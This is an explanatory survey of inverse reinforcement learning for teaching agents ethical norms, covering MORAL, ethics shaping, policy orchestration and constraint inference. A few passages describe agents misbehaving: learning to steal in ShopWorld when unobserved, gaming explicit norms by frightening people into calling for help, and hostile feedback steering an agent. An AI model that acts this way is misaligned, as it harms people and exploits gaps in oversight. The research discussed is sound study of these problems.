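Suppose the only decision is whether to stop for a pedestrian. The demonstrators stop 80% of the time and the agent 50%. The best discriminator sets $e^f$ to 0.8 for stopping and 0.2 for driving on, so $D$ is 0.62 for stopping and 0.29 for driving on. The agent's reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ for stopping and $-0.92$ for driving on. The agent therefore stops more often, until it also stops 80% of the time and the discriminator can do no better than guess. At that point, $f$ is 1.39 higher for stopping than for driving on.

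### What one choice reveals

If the driver chooses route A once, and we assume she made no mistake, then $5 - 4w < 3 + w$, so her weight on safety is more than 0.4. She may care slightly more about time than about safety, or she may not care about time at all. Under the maximum-entropy method, the probability of choosing A keeps rising as $w$ increases to 1, so the best fit to this one cautious trip is a weight of 1, which is worse than leaving the weight undetermined.

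Her choices in other situations narrow the range. If roadworks lengthen route A to 9 minutes and she switches to B, her weight on safety is below two thirds. But these limits depend on how someone scored the risk. If the scores for A and B were 2 and 8 instead of 1 and 4, her original choice would only imply a weight above 0.25. The inference also assumes that she knew about both routes. If she had never heard of route B, her choice would not show how much she values safety.

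### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if we knew someone's policy perfectly, many reward functions would still explain it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much ambiguity remains under different assumptions about the demonstrator. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator behaves optimally. A reward of zero for everything then explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each step of a task that never ends, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

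Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this freedom to rescale unproblematic because it does not change what the demonstrator prefers. That is true if the learned reward is the only one, but a designer who adds a learned ethical reward to a task reward needs to know its scale. Doubling the ethical reward doubles the number of parcels the agent must deliver to offset a violation. Demonstrations of ethical conduct alone cannot determine that number, so the designer has to set it.

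Some ambiguity causes trouble only when the environment changes. A learned score for turning left may include the benefits of the street that the turn leads to. If the street closes, the score is too high. Fu and colleagues therefore split their score into two parts:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $g$ is meant to capture the reward, and $h$ how promising each state is. After training, the designer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and the states are connected in a suitable way.

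Demonstrations in several environments also help narrow down the reward, as the driver's choices before and during the roadworks did. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining environments reduces the ambiguity for demonstrators who fit an extended maximum-entropy model. Skalse and Abate also point out that an agent does not need a person's true reward if it only has to imitate them in familiar surroundings, but a system meant to discover what people want does need it.

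### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that we know how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if we do not. They call this process the planner, which takes a reward and produces a policy, and includes any biases, forgetfulness and confusion the person has. A reward $R$ and a planner $p$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

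Suppose a courier stops to help every time someone falls over. The obvious explanation is that she values helping and acts sensibly, but she could also hate helping and always choose the worst action by her own standards, or care about nothing and stop out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and watching her in more places would not eliminate any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. An agent that relies on such observations alone therefore has no useful guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

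Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A realistic account of a person has to describe many human biases, which takes a long program. The explanation that the courier acts out of habit requires little more than a list of what she does. The explanation that she hates helping and always chooses badly is only two minus signs longer than the realistic account. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition.

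The data cannot rule out a courier who always does the opposite of what she wants, so researchers exclude her by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. If a man walks into a glass door, for example, people conclude that he did not see it. People evidently share many such assumptions, and a designer has to build some of them into the algorithm.

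The same problem arises with ordinary mistakes. The estimate of 0.57 for the driver's weight on safety depends on how much noise we assume in her choices. If her choices are twice as sensitive to differences between routes as we assumed, the same seven days out of ten imply a weight of 0.48, meaning she cares slightly more about time than about safety. If they are half as sensitive, the weight is 0.74. Her choices between other pairs of routes could show which weight is right, but only if she is equally consistent in all of them.

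People's errors also follow patterns. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although psychologists have found otherwise. If a driver repeatedly checks her phone and misses her turning, an algorithm that expects only random errors may conclude that she likes the longer road. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications and examines how much of the error researchers have to remove. A study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, found that a wrong model can produce large errors in the reward and that a better model reduces them. Researchers in another study tried to learn the model of behaviour from data but ran into serious practical difficulties.

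### Adding learned ethics to a task reward

Two early systems left the task reward in place and used demonstrations only for the ethics. Wu and Lin called their method ethics shaping. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the designer of a shopping robot could use recordings of people strolling through a shopping district instead of expert shoppers. Their program does not infer a reward that explains these recordings. It estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, compares this with the agent's own probabilities, and adds a bonus or penalty to the task reward:

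$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D_{\text{KL}} & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ more than people do, and people rarely choose it} \\ \;\;\, c_p D_{\text{KL}} & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ less than people do, and people usually choose it} \\ \;\;\, 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's probabilities differ from people's in that state, and is zero when they match. The designer sets $c_n$, $c_p$, and the thresholds for "rarely" and "usually".

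In one test, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It earned 20 points for the milk and lost 1 for every other step. There were 16 babies in the room, five of them crying, but the task reward did not account for them. The robot had 48,620 shortest routes to choose from, so it could often treat the babies better without losing points. With ethics shaping, it ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also comforted more than the demonstrators had. In a driving test, the car hit far fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions. In another driving test, it picked up more confused elderly people from the road, but its driving score fell slightly.

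But Wu and Lin generated the "human" data with programs instead of recording people. The programs followed ethical rules, such as walking at random and avoiding quiet babies with a probability of 0.95. In the test with the cats, the rule was to avoid cats first and collisions second, a priority few real drivers would share. The experiments show that an agent can learn a rule from such data, but not whether recordings of real people contain the right rules.

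The method can also penalise behaviour just for being unusual. Passers-by rarely walk up to a stranger's front door, so a delivery robot trained on recordings of them could lose points for every delivery. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with many goals and limit their claims to ethical decisions unrelated to the agent's task. This should help, but someone has to determine which decisions are unrelated.

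*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) kept the task and the ethics in separate policies. Its Pac-Man agent is the one that Knoks and Slavkovik criticised for mixing game points with morality. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for winning and 200 for eating a ghost, which he can do only briefly after swallowing a special capsule. He loses 500 points if a ghost catches him and 1 point per step. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the agent to stop eating ghosts, but taught it this only through 100 demonstrations. These also came from a program, which lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

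Inverse reinforcement learning then produced a reward with four entries, which Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled to about the same overall size as the game's own reward. The table omits the penalty for each step and compares the result with the reward used to generate the demonstrations.

| Event | Reward behind the demonstrations | Learned reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 3 |
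| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | −800 | −930 |
| Being caught | −500 | −225 |

The learned reward gets the ban on eating ghosts right. A policy trained on it ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the maximum of about 1,370 possible without eating ghosts. A policy trained on the ordinary game reward averaged 1,676. The learned reward's other entries are far from the originals, which made little difference in this maze but could matter elsewhere. Suppose Pac-Man could avoid being caught and win only by eating one ghost. Under the original reward, eating the ghost scores higher than being caught (−300 versus −500), but under the learned reward it scores lower (−877 versus −225).

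A third program, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of the two policies to follow. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best in which circumstances. For each option it keeps an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, draws a plausible value from each, and picks the higher one, so it experiments early on and settles down later. It considers only how far away the nearest edible ghost is. After each step it receives

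$$\lambda\,(r_C + \gamma V_C) + (1-\lambda)(r_R + \gamma V_R)$$

where $r_C$ is the learned ethical reward for the step, $r_R$ is the game reward, and $V_C$ and $V_R$ estimate the returns still to come under the corresponding policies. The designer chooses $\lambda$.

With moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator learned to follow the game policy until Pac-Man swallowed a capsule, switch to the ethical policy while ghosts were edible, and then switch back. An observer can see which policy is in use at any moment, which is the kind of interpretability that Noothigattu and colleagues wanted. But $\lambda$ has the usual problems of a linear weight. The agent ate many ghosts at $\lambda = 0.215$ and almost none just above 0.22. The position of this jump has no moral meaning, because it depends on the rescaling. If Noothigattu and colleagues had made the learned reward twice as large, the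 jump would have come at about 0.12.

The algorithm also had a feature that counted the ghosts eaten, so it didn't have to discover that ghosts mattered, only that eating them was bad. With real demonstrations, someone would have to supply the features or train a neural network to find them. People would also demonstrate different standards, a problem discussed in the next section.

### What people do and what they ought to do

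An agent could know exactly what someone wants and still not know whether that person behaves well. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates this with "ShopWorld", in which an agent finds a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it. Buying the trinket yields 30 points. Stealing it yields 60, minus 100 if the shop catches the thief. If we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing yields more on average when the chance of being caught is below 30%. An ordinary agent learns to steal, and so does an agent that infers its reward from the first one's behaviour.

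The demonstrator here is an artificial thief, so the example is not evidence of how often real people steal, but the argument does not require such evidence. If most drivers in a city exceed the speed limit near schools, an algorithm can record this correctly and learn that speeding is fine. Kasenberg writes in the blog post *AI Ethics* that people do not always do what is right, so observed behaviour cannot be the only source of an agent's norms. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result, which concerns the gap between what people do and what they want, to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Arnold and colleagues add the gap between what people want and what is right.

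Arnold and colleagues also doubt that behaviour reveals enough about the norm behind it. A nurse who calls a doctor and one who holds the patient's hand may be following the same norm in different ways. Well-behaved people also rarely demonstrate what to do after a serious wrong, because they seldom commit one. Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this with a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's last signal gave consent. The patient signalled only occasionally, and the robot's state did not include the last signal. In each of 500 trials, a standard algorithm gave the robot a policy that was wrong in 30% to 70% of steps.

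Any policy that used only the current state would have done badly here, no matter how the robot learned it. Adding the last signal to the state would solve the problem, just as remembering whom the robot helped last solved the turn-taking problem. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers cannot know which parts of the past will matter for a norm the agent has yet to learn. They acknowledge that an agent with a learned memory might find this out for itself, but people might then be unable to tell what it remembers. Wu and Lin claimed that their method handled such norms because it could keep updating its data. Updating the data would help if people's norms changed over the years, but not if the robot's current duty depends on what the patient said ten minutes ago.

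One reply to the moral objection is to choose the demonstrators carefully. A designer could record only drivers with good safety records, or tell drivers to drive as they think everyone should. Learning can also make up for random lapses. Wu and Lin's simulated people sometimes ignored crying babies, yet the robot that learned from them comforted more babies than they did. But learning does not correct faults that the chosen demonstrators share. The designer also needs a standard for choosing good drivers, and has to justify it without relying on the demonstrations.

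Arnold and colleagues prefer to state norms explicitly and let the agent maximise its reward only among the actions that satisfy them as far as possible. People can read such norms, correct them and use them to ask the agent for its reasons. Kasenberg and colleagues describe how an agent could learn these norms from behaviour, so people need not write them by hand. Their algorithm searches for a short statement in a logic that can express "always", "next" and "until". A good statement is one that the demonstrators rarely violate but an agent acting at random often does. They measure violations by the number of steps that would have to be deleted from a record of behaviour to make the rest comply.

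They tested the method on a grid of 16 squares with demonstrators who followed no norm and only maximised random rewards. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed the inferred norms earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. Their logic can express the right norm for the care robot, but they say their algorithm would take a long time to find it. The method could also learn from ShopWorld that one should leave without paying. But a person who read this rule would reject it at once, whereas the same lesson might go unnoticed in a neural network.

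Recent work mostly combines learned and written norms. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that learning from data alone does not guarantee what the system learns. In his design, a supervisor reasons about explicit norms and their exceptions while the agent learns its task, and a separate algorithm uses data to extract the reasons behind the supervisor's decisions. Alcaraz also warns of norm avoidance, in which agents game explicit norms. For example, if a robot may enter a private garden only when someone inside calls for help, it might learn to frighten people into calling. *HAVA*, by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, also combines written and learned norms, and adjusts the agent's rewards according to how well it complies. Written norms suit safety and legal rules, while social customs are harder to spell out and so are better learned.

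*Learning the Value Systems of Agents* instead learns a separate reward for each value, so that people can see which value the agent has misunderstood. It starts with a predefined list of relevant values. It also finds that values are hard to tell apart when they usually go together in the data. If the safest roads are usually also the most comfortable, a driver's choices reveal little about which of the two she cares about.

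People can also correct the agent after it has learned. A demonstration shows one acceptable way to act, while a correction can mark an action as wrong even if many people do it. The moral judge in Dargasz's bridge experiment worked this way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and concluded that alignment is best understood as a continuing process between people and agents. That view fits ongoing correction better than a single round of training. Whoever makes the corrections, like Dargasz's judge, has to decide what is right. People can also correct only what they notice, and in ShopWorld, stealing benefits the agent because the shop seldom notices it.

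## Combining demonstrations from people who disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward to a set of demonstrations, which makes sense if they all reflect the same priorities. Suppose half the demonstrations come from a driver who always takes route A, the slower and safer route in the earlier example, and half from a driver who always takes the faster route B. The maximum-entropy method fits this even split with a weight of 0.4 on safety, which makes the two routes equally good. The resulting reward describes a driver with no preference between the routes, but both drivers have one.

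Copying the pooled recordings directly can be worse. Suppose the delivery robot starts each day at a random point on a long street, with offices at the north end and a care home at the south end. One courier always walks north to deliver parcels, and another always walks south to help people. A program that copies how often the couriers went each way from each point will send the robot north on some steps and south on others, so it sometimes turns round before reaching either end. A robot that always walked to the nearer end would reach each end as often as the copying robot, and usually sooner, so it would do better at both jobs.

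Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that in some tasks a policy copied from pooled experts falls short of another policy on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible return, no matter how much data it learns from. Their remedy is to train a separate policy for each expert but share the data wherever the experts agree. Each policy learns only from its own expert in states where two experts took different actions, and from everyone in all other states. Each expert then has to supply enough data to cover the disputed states, instead of every state in the task.

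Sharing demonstrations between experts is risky when data are scarce. If nobody recorded the careful driver at a school crossing, the program finds no disagreement there and uses the fast driver's behaviour in the careful driver's policy. The method also produces one policy per expert, so someone with one robot and two experts still has to choose between the two policies.

### How MORAL works

MORAL, the method that Peschl and colleagues tested on the delivery robot, learns a separate reward from each expert and then uses pairwise comparisons to decide how much each reward should count. The method has five steps:

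1. For each expert, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward and a policy that imitates the expert.
2. The program normalises each reward by dividing it by the size of the return that the imitating policy earns from it.
3. The program starts with a range of possible weights for the rewards, all equally likely, and trains an agent on the average weights.
4. During training, the program searches pairs of the agent's recent trajectories for the comparison that should reveal most about the weights.
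5. A person says which trajectory in that pair is better. The program updates the probabilities of the weights, and training continues from step 4 with the new average.

The designer can also include a hand-written task reward, which gets a weight in the same way.

To see how the update works, suppose there are only two possible weightings, both equally likely at first. One gives the first expert 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the other does the reverse. The person compares two trajectories. The first scores 1 on the first expert's reward and 0 on the second's, and the second scores 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives the second trajectory a 35% chance of being chosen under the first weighting and a 65% chance under the other. If the person picks the second trajectory, the probability of the weighting that favours the second expert rises from 50% to 65%, and that expert's average weight rises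 from 0.5 to 0.59.

Without normalisation, the learned rewards might be 20 times as large. The same answer would then raise the probability to more than 99.999%, so one careless click would be enough to decide the outcome.

However, normalisation does not put the experts on a common scale. Suppose an expert's reward gives a return of 10 for good conduct and 4 for standing idle. Adding 0.2 to the reward at each of 50 steps raises these returns to 20 and 14. The best policy stays the same, but the normalised difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3. As the previous section explained, demonstrations cannot determine such constants. Learning the weights from people's comparisons can compensate by giving that expert a larger weight, which is a good reason not to fix the weights in advance.

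The rule for choosing questions can give top scores to uninformative ones. For each pair of trajectories, the program calculates how much of the range of weights each possible answer would eliminate on average, and scores the pair by the smaller amount. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the highest score goes to any pair for which the average prediction is an even split. The pair in the example qualifies because the two weightings predict opposite answers. Two identical trajectories also qualify, although comparing them would reveal nothing. When updating the weights, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry probability with $\min(1, e^{d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the trajectories' scores. If the program also uses this formula to choose questions, identical pairs score zero.

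### What the agent learns for given weights

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about the policy that results from fixed weights. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the reward $r_i$ learned from expert $i$ assigns a probability $p_i(\tau)$ to every trajectory $\tau$. Suppose the weights $w_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of the rewards plus a bonus for acting randomly. The best policy is then

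$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the same divergence as in ethics shaping, compares the agent's whole trajectories with each expert's. The agent behaves as much like all the experts as it can, with a larger penalty for departing from an expert who has a larger weight.

The divergence from expert $i$ equals the average log-probability of the agent's choices, minus its average return under $r_i$, plus a constant that the agent cannot affect. Minimising the weighted sum of these divergences is therefore the same as maximising the weighted sum of the returns plus the bonus for randomness.

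This differs from pooling the recordings. The next table gives invented probabilities for two experts choosing between the three doors from the earlier example. The last column shows the theorem's policy for equal weights, which is calculated by multiplying the two experts' probabilities for each door, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Door | First expert | Second expert | Pooled recordings | Combined rewards |
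|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, to the offices | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 14% |
| B, to the care home | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 14% |
| C, to the ordinary street | 39% | 39% | 39% | 72% |

The combination favours actions that both experts are willing to take and mostly avoids actions that either would almost never take. No weights on parcels and people could make door C the best choice, but weights on these learned rewards can, because the rewards reflect how likely each expert is to use a door, and both often use C. If neither expert ever used C, the agent would have no reason to use it either.

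The theorem concerns the normalised rewards the agent trains on, which describe the experts less exactly than the original rewards do. For example, dividing a reward by 10 makes a trajectory that the expert was 148 times as likely to produce as another appear only 1.6 times as likely. When the designer adds a task reward, the agent maximises its task return minus a penalty for departing from the experts, and the person's answers determine how strict the penalty is for each expert.

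### Rescuing people from a fire

The first experiment, called Emergency, takes place on a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps. The task reward gives 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher and nothing for helping anyone. MORAL learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent that Peschl and colleagues had trained to save as many people as possible. A program answered the comparisons by choosing the trajectory that saved more people or, if they tied, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

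After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and had a fire score of 40.08. This score must be the number of steps at the extinguisher, since 75 steps worth 0.1 each total only 7.5. With ten comparisons, the agent already saved everyone reliably but spent less time on the fire.

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone. After 1,000 comparisons, the agent trained with that method saved 5.62 people but had a fire score of only 12.32. Peschl and colleagues suggest that a single reward model can lose what it has learned about the fire as it learns more about saving people.

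The comparison is uneven because MORAL also had the demonstrations and a task reward that already counted time at the extinguisher as good. The older method had to learn that this time was good from the answers, and it could do so only when both trajectories saved the same number of people. A closer comparison would have been with a 2018 method by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which uses both demonstrations and comparisons. Emergency also has only one expert, so it tests adding a learned norm to a task but not handling disagreement.

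### Parcels, people and dirty tiles

The demonstrations in the second experiment, Delivery, do disagree. One set came from an agent that helped people and the other from an agent that cleaned dirty tiles. Both agents avoided vases. MORAL combined the two learned rewards with a task reward of one point per delivery. In each run, a program answered 25 comparisons according to a target ratio of deliveries to people helped to tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. The runs covered every ratio that can be made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

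Most of the resulting agents came close to their target ratios, and few were dominated by others. For some ratios, the agent delivered a reasonable number of parcels without breaking any vases.

However, the simulated person in this experiment judges trajectories only by their proportions. With a target of 1:1:1, it prefers one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to nine, eight and eight, a preference hardly any real person would share. The agents still did well in absolute terms because the rewards encouraged them to do more of everything, and the simulated person's answers only had to adjust the balance.

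Peschl and colleagues again tried the 2017 method, with 5,000 comparisons and three of the ratios. They could not give it the same answers, because those did not cover vases. Instead, a program chose whichever trajectory was closer to MORAL's average results. The older method roughly matched the ratios but did worse overall, and for two of the three ratios it failed to learn to avoid vases. Because the target was MORAL's own performance, the test could show the older method falling short of MORAL but did not reward it for doing better.

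More comparisons brought the agents closer to their targets when the program chose informative pairs, but with randomly chosen pairs, 50 comparisons gave worse results than 25. Peschl and colleagues then replaced some of the 50 answers with random ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when 10% of the answers were random and more slowly after that. With informative pairs and 30% random answers, MORAL was still slightly more accurate than with randomly chosen pairs and perfect answers.

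This is a fairly easy test. A random answer is right half the time, so if 30% of answers are random, about 15% are wrong, and these errors tend to cancel out. Someone who consistently overlooks the people at the edge of the screen would make errors in the same direction, which would not cancel out.

### Hostile answers

Peschl and colleagues also tested what happens when the person giving the answers wants the agent to misbehave. They removed the task reward, kept the two learned rewards, and had a program answer by picking whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent received 25 such answers but still broke fewer vases as training went on.

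The answers can only change the weights, and the weights cannot be negative. Suppose breaking a vase loses 0.2 points under one expert's reward and 0.5 under the other's. With any weights that add up to 1, the combined penalty is between 0.2 and 0.5, so no answer can make breaking a vase worthwhile in itself.

This protection holds only if every reward in the mixture discourages the behaviour. The delivery reward in the main Delivery experiment did not, so a hostile person could have shifted most of the weight onto deliveries and made the agent drive over any vase on its shortest path. Even where the protection holds, a hostile person can decide anything the experts disagree about, for example by making the agent clean tiles while people wait for help.

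The protection blocks good advice as effectively as bad advice. If both experts speed past a school, no set of answers can teach the agent to slow down there, because none of the available rewards favours it.

### Limits of MORAL

In both experiments, programs supplied the demonstrations and the answers, and the larger grid had 256 squares. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to be as consistent as the programs. They also doubt that learning a separate reward for each expert would be feasible with large collections of real recordings, which also often lack labels. They suggest using a program to find the main types of behaviour instead.

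The learned rewards also depend on the situations in which the program learned them. MORAL keeps the part of the adversarial score that Fu and colleagues discard after training. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a new agent on a learned reward, which suggests that the reward depended on the behaviour of the agent it was learned alongside.

The questions ask people to compare trajectories from the agent's current behaviour, so a person may never see the trajectory they would like best. If the agent has not yet learned how to help people, for example, no pair will include a trajectory in which it helps. The limits of linear weights described earlier also apply, so the answers cannot teach MORAL a strict priority or a max-min rule over the learned rewards, unless some set of weights produces the same policy.

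Unlike policy orchestration, which switches between a task policy and an ethical one, MORAL doesn't require the designer to set the weight by hand. But it blends everything into one policy, so an observer can no longer see which standard the agent is following at a given moment.

MORAL also leaves the experts' disagreement unresolved. Its second stage needs a single person to decide how much each expert counts, and the experts have no say unless that person consults them. In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the master's thesis behind MORAL, Peschl (2021) acknowledges that correctly translating human goals into a machine does not settle which values the machine should have. He hopes that agents compatible with many values will make this question easier, because people can adjust the balance after the rewards have been learned. This helps the person who sets the balance, but it does not show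 that they are the right person to set it.

### Inferring weights for known objectives

The problem is simpler if designers have already defined the objectives, because a program then has to infer only their weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers these weights for one user at a time, from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. With demonstrations, it looks for the weights under which a trained policy would most probably have taken the user's actions. It searches from several starting points and averages the results to make the estimate more robust. The average may be a poor fit, however, if very different sets of weights explain the user's actions equally well.

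Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, use the example of a manager who schedules shifts and has to balance holiday requests, an even workload and staff training. Their algorithm computes the best schedule under its current weights and compares it with the manager's. If the manager granted more holiday requests than the computed schedule does, the algorithm raises the weight on those requests. Kitaoka and Eto prove that if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the gap between the two schedules' scores gets as close as desired to its minimum.

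The proof guarantees the smallest possible gap, but the weights may not describe any of the people who gave the demonstrations. Suppose one manager grants every holiday request and ignores workload, and another does the reverse. If those are the only two possible schedules, and each scores 1 on its manager's objective and 0 on the other, equal weights give the smallest gap for the pooled data. The algorithm would reliably converge on weights that describe a manager who is indifferent between the schedules, just as the maximum-entropy method did with the two drivers.

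### Rules that everyone follows

The two experts in Delivery disagreed about priorities, but both avoided vases. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning such shared rules directly. The paper's example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method forbids behaviour that would have earned the expert a high reward but that the expert avoided. With demonstrations of only one task, it tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of several tasks make the rules less strict, because someone making a sandwich may never open the dishwasher, but someone clearing the table will. Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks.

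In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner and colleagues present a method that does not require the agent to know what each demonstrator wants. The drivers in their example may have different routes and styles, but they all stay in lane and keep their distance from other cars. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the agent may behave in any way that matches, on average, a mixture of the demonstrators, and must treat everything else as unsafe.

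Suppose one driver averages 0.2 close passes of cyclists per trip and takes 10 minutes, while another averages one close pass and takes 6 minutes. An equal mixture of the two averages 0.6 close passes and 8 minutes. This is acceptable, because if both drivers keep an average within a limit, any mixture of them does too. But a driver who never passes close to a cyclist and takes 12 minutes would count as unsafe, because no mixture of the first two has those averages.

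*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method that infers shared rules and individual priorities together. MOCI doesn't need labels showing who gave each demonstration, but the designer has to specify how many types of people there are. The method first estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type. It then fits a set of weights to each type with the maximum-entropy method, and finally identifies places that nobody entered as candidates to forbid. It repeats these steps several times.

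Forbidding a place that every recording avoids makes the recordings more likely. Suppose there are 100 equally attractive routes, 30 of which cross a pond. Each route has a probability of 1 in 100 if crossing is allowed, but if it is forbidden, each remaining route has a probability of 1 in 70. The program forbids a place if doing so raises the average log-probability of the recordings by more than a threshold. Forbidding the pond raises it by 0.36. Forbidding a quiet corner that only two of the 100 routes cross raises it by 0.02, which is above a threshold of 0.01 but below one of 0.05. Yet 20 people choosing routes at random would all miss that corner about two times out of three, so a program with a low threshold would often forbid places that people avoided only by chance.

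Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on grids with grass, rocks and impassable water. They mixed ten trajectories from a simulated walker that prefers grass with ten from one that prefers rocks. MOCI identified the water as forbidden and recovered each walker's preferred terrain, but it also forbade some harmless squares that neither had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

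Handling disagreement does not seem to explain this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 sets of mixed recordings, the average error was 0.0267 assuming one type of walker and 0.0233 assuming two, a small difference given how much the results varied. This is plausible because both walkers avoided the water, and a program can detect that shared behavior without identifying which walker likes rocks. The second type matters for learning what each walker prefers.

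A strict rule would protect the vases better than MORAL does, because no weights can override it. But a false rule would be just as strict. If every courier in the recordings happens to avoid a certain street, the program may forbid it, and the people who live there will get neither parcels nor help. MOCI also cannot represent rules that people usually follow but sometimes break, such as a speed limit. Shah and colleagues hope to apply MOCI to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how much they would endure to live longer.

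### Larger tasks and real people

Demonstrations can also help an agent find good policies when the rewards are already known. In *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) first calculate the reward vector that each demonstration earns. They then find the weights at which the best demonstration changes. For example, it changes from Rusher to Courier when a vase counts for half as much as a parcel. The agent trains at whichever of these weights lets it gain most from the demonstrations. At first it follows a demonstration until near the end of the episode, then takes over. As its results improve, it takes over earlier, and its own trajectories replace any demonstrations they surpass.

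In three simulated tasks, this method learned faster than two leading multi-objective algorithms and finished with better results, averaged over many sets of weights. In one task, a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and Lu and colleagues made the demonstrations by playing it by hand. The demonstrations for the other two tasks came from a fixed list of actions and a partly trained agent.

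These demonstrations are only a starting point, so the agent keeps any norms they contain only if the rewards include them. For ethical purposes, the method helps designers who have already written good rewards but does not supply the values they left out.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, move from grids to simulated robots, including one that runs, one that hops and an arm that closes a drawer. Their method learns a separate reward for each of several teachers, using that teacher's comparisons rather than demonstrations. At the same time, it trains a set of policies that give the teachers different weights. Adikari and colleagues report that it outperformed the alternatives they tried and came closest to an agent trained on the true rewards.

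The teachers in these experiments are simulated, and the standard version of LEMUR would be demanding for real people. It starts with each teacher's exact weights and varies them slightly from one question to the next. A real teacher would have to say, for example, which of two clips is better if speed counted for 60% and energy for 40%, and then answer again for 55% and 45%. Adikari and colleagues report that the method still finds effective compromises with ordinary comparisons, which people could answer more easily. MORAL chooses one compromise, but LEMUR gives the people affected a set of policies, and they still have to agree on which one the robot will use.

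## Learning what values mean and how people rank them from comparisons

A reward learned from someone's demonstrations combines what that person considers safe or helpful with how much safety and helpfulness matter to them. MORAL can give one expert's whole reward more weight, but it cannot change how much safety matters while keeping that expert's idea of safety. To do that, a program has to learn value definitions and value priorities separately. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and his co-authors have developed ways to do this, learning the definitions from pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations.

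### Grading behaviour that nobody would demonstrate

Suppose a careful driver always passes a school at 20 km/h. Recordings of her driving show that she prefers 20 to 40 or 60, but they don't show how she compares 40 with 60. If we assume she makes no mistakes, a safety reward of 1 for 20 and 0 for either higher speed explains her behaviour. A reward of 1 for 20, 0.8 for 40 and −5 for 60 explains it just as well.

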